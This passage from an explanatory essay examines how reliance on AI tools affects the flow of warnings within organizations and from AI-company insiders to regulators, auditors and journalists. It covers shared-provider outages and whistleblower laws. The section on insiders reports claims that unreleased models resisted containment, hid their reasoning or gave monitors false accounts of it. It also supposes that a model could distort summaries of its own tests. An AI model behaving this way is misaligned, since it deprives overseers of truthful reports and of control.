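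| Share of the 20 problems that AI search finds | Problems that go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| One third | 10 |
| Two thirds | 5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how many of the problems AI search finds. If it finds more than a third, warnings should come earlier overall, even if people talk less. The calculation assumes that AI and people find problems independently. If AI mostly finds the problems that people still mention to each other, it has to find more than a third to make up for the lost conversations. That is a real possibility, because a search can find only what somebody has recorded, and many early worries are never recorded.

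Someone also has to notice a problem before anyone can report it through any channel. If AI advice reduces the effort people put into learning, as in the knowledge-collapse model, fewer of them may recognize that something is wrong.

### When everyone depends on one hub

Resilience also depends on whether warnings still get through when part of the network fails. Suppose ten organizations exchange information through a hub, so that nine of them communicate only through the tenth. Alternatively, suppose the ten form a ring, and each communicates with its two neighbours. For each arrangement, the table gives the share of the remaining pairs that can still reach each other after a loss.

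| What fails | Hub network | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| One organization other than the hub | 100% | 100% |
| The hub | 0% | – |
| Two organizations at random, on average | 80% | 67% |

The hub network withstands random losses better than the ring does. Two random failures include the hub only one time in five, and otherwise the remaining organizations all stay connected. In the ring, two failures usually split the survivors into two groups. But if the hub fails, the other nine organizations in the hub network can't reach each other. Eight direct ties between them, in the right places, would be enough to keep them all connected.

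When many organizations use the same few AI providers to search, summarize and route information, those providers take on some of the hub's role. A second provider may offer less protection than it seems to. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many other services, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a firm that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

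If two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. But if both rely on a supplier that is down 0.1% of the time, that supplier alone will take them both down for almost nine hours a year.

Employees will notice an outage of a few hours and can phone each other until the service returns, provided they still know whom to phone. A hidden fault could do more damage. If a widely used email filter wrongly ranks a certain kind of warning low, it will do so in every organization that uses it, and each will think that few such warnings were sent. An outside acquaintance who uses a different filter, or none, might mention the warning and expose the fault.

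A shared provider that discovers such a fault can also correct it for all its customers at once, whereas a hundred organizations with their own filters would each have to find and fix their own faults. So dependence on a hub makes failures more likely to happen everywhere at the same time, but not necessarily more frequent.

### What insiders tell the people who oversee AI

Oversight of AI companies also relies on informal contacts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or given monitors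 a false account of it. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Different overseers can use such information in different ways. A regulator can ask to examine a model only if it knows the model exists. An auditor works largely from the documents a company supplies, and an employee can point out which ones are missing. Company boards hear mostly from executives, and several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Journalists can tell the public about disagreements among a company's experts that an official safety report may leave out, much as NASA's minutes left out the foam.

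The two dozen anonymous sources are a small share of the companies' staff, people who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues, and readers can't check the tests the sources describe. But neither company denied the account in its quoted response. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

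Insiders would matter even more if companies kept their best models for internal use, which Mills reports they are debating. Outside researchers can test a public model and publish what they find, but almost everyone who sees an internal model misbehave works for the company.

AI could reduce the number of those witnesses. Suppose 100 people see a worrying test result, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it to someone outside. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87%. If AI agents run most of the tests and only 10 people see the result, the chance falls to 18%. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real employees influence each other. However, agents might also find dangerous behaviour that no human tester would have found.

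A further problem arises if the AI that summarizes test results for managers is the model under test or a closely related one. A human colleague may leave out bad news out of carelessness or ambition. Mills's sources describe models that mislead their monitors, and such a model might distort a summary of its own behaviour. A conversation between two people who have read the original records is a useful check.

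The law protects some employees who report risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with authority over them. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the act covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't list journalists among the protected recipients. Someone in another department who hears about a dangerous test over lunch would have to rely on other laws.

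The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act. These rules also protect contractors and former employees, and sometimes people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

Such laws make it safer to report a concern once someone has one. But an employee who has seen a single odd result may not think it worth reporting until a colleague on another team mentions seeing the same thing. If both ask an AI instead of each other whether the result is normal, neither may ever have enough to report.
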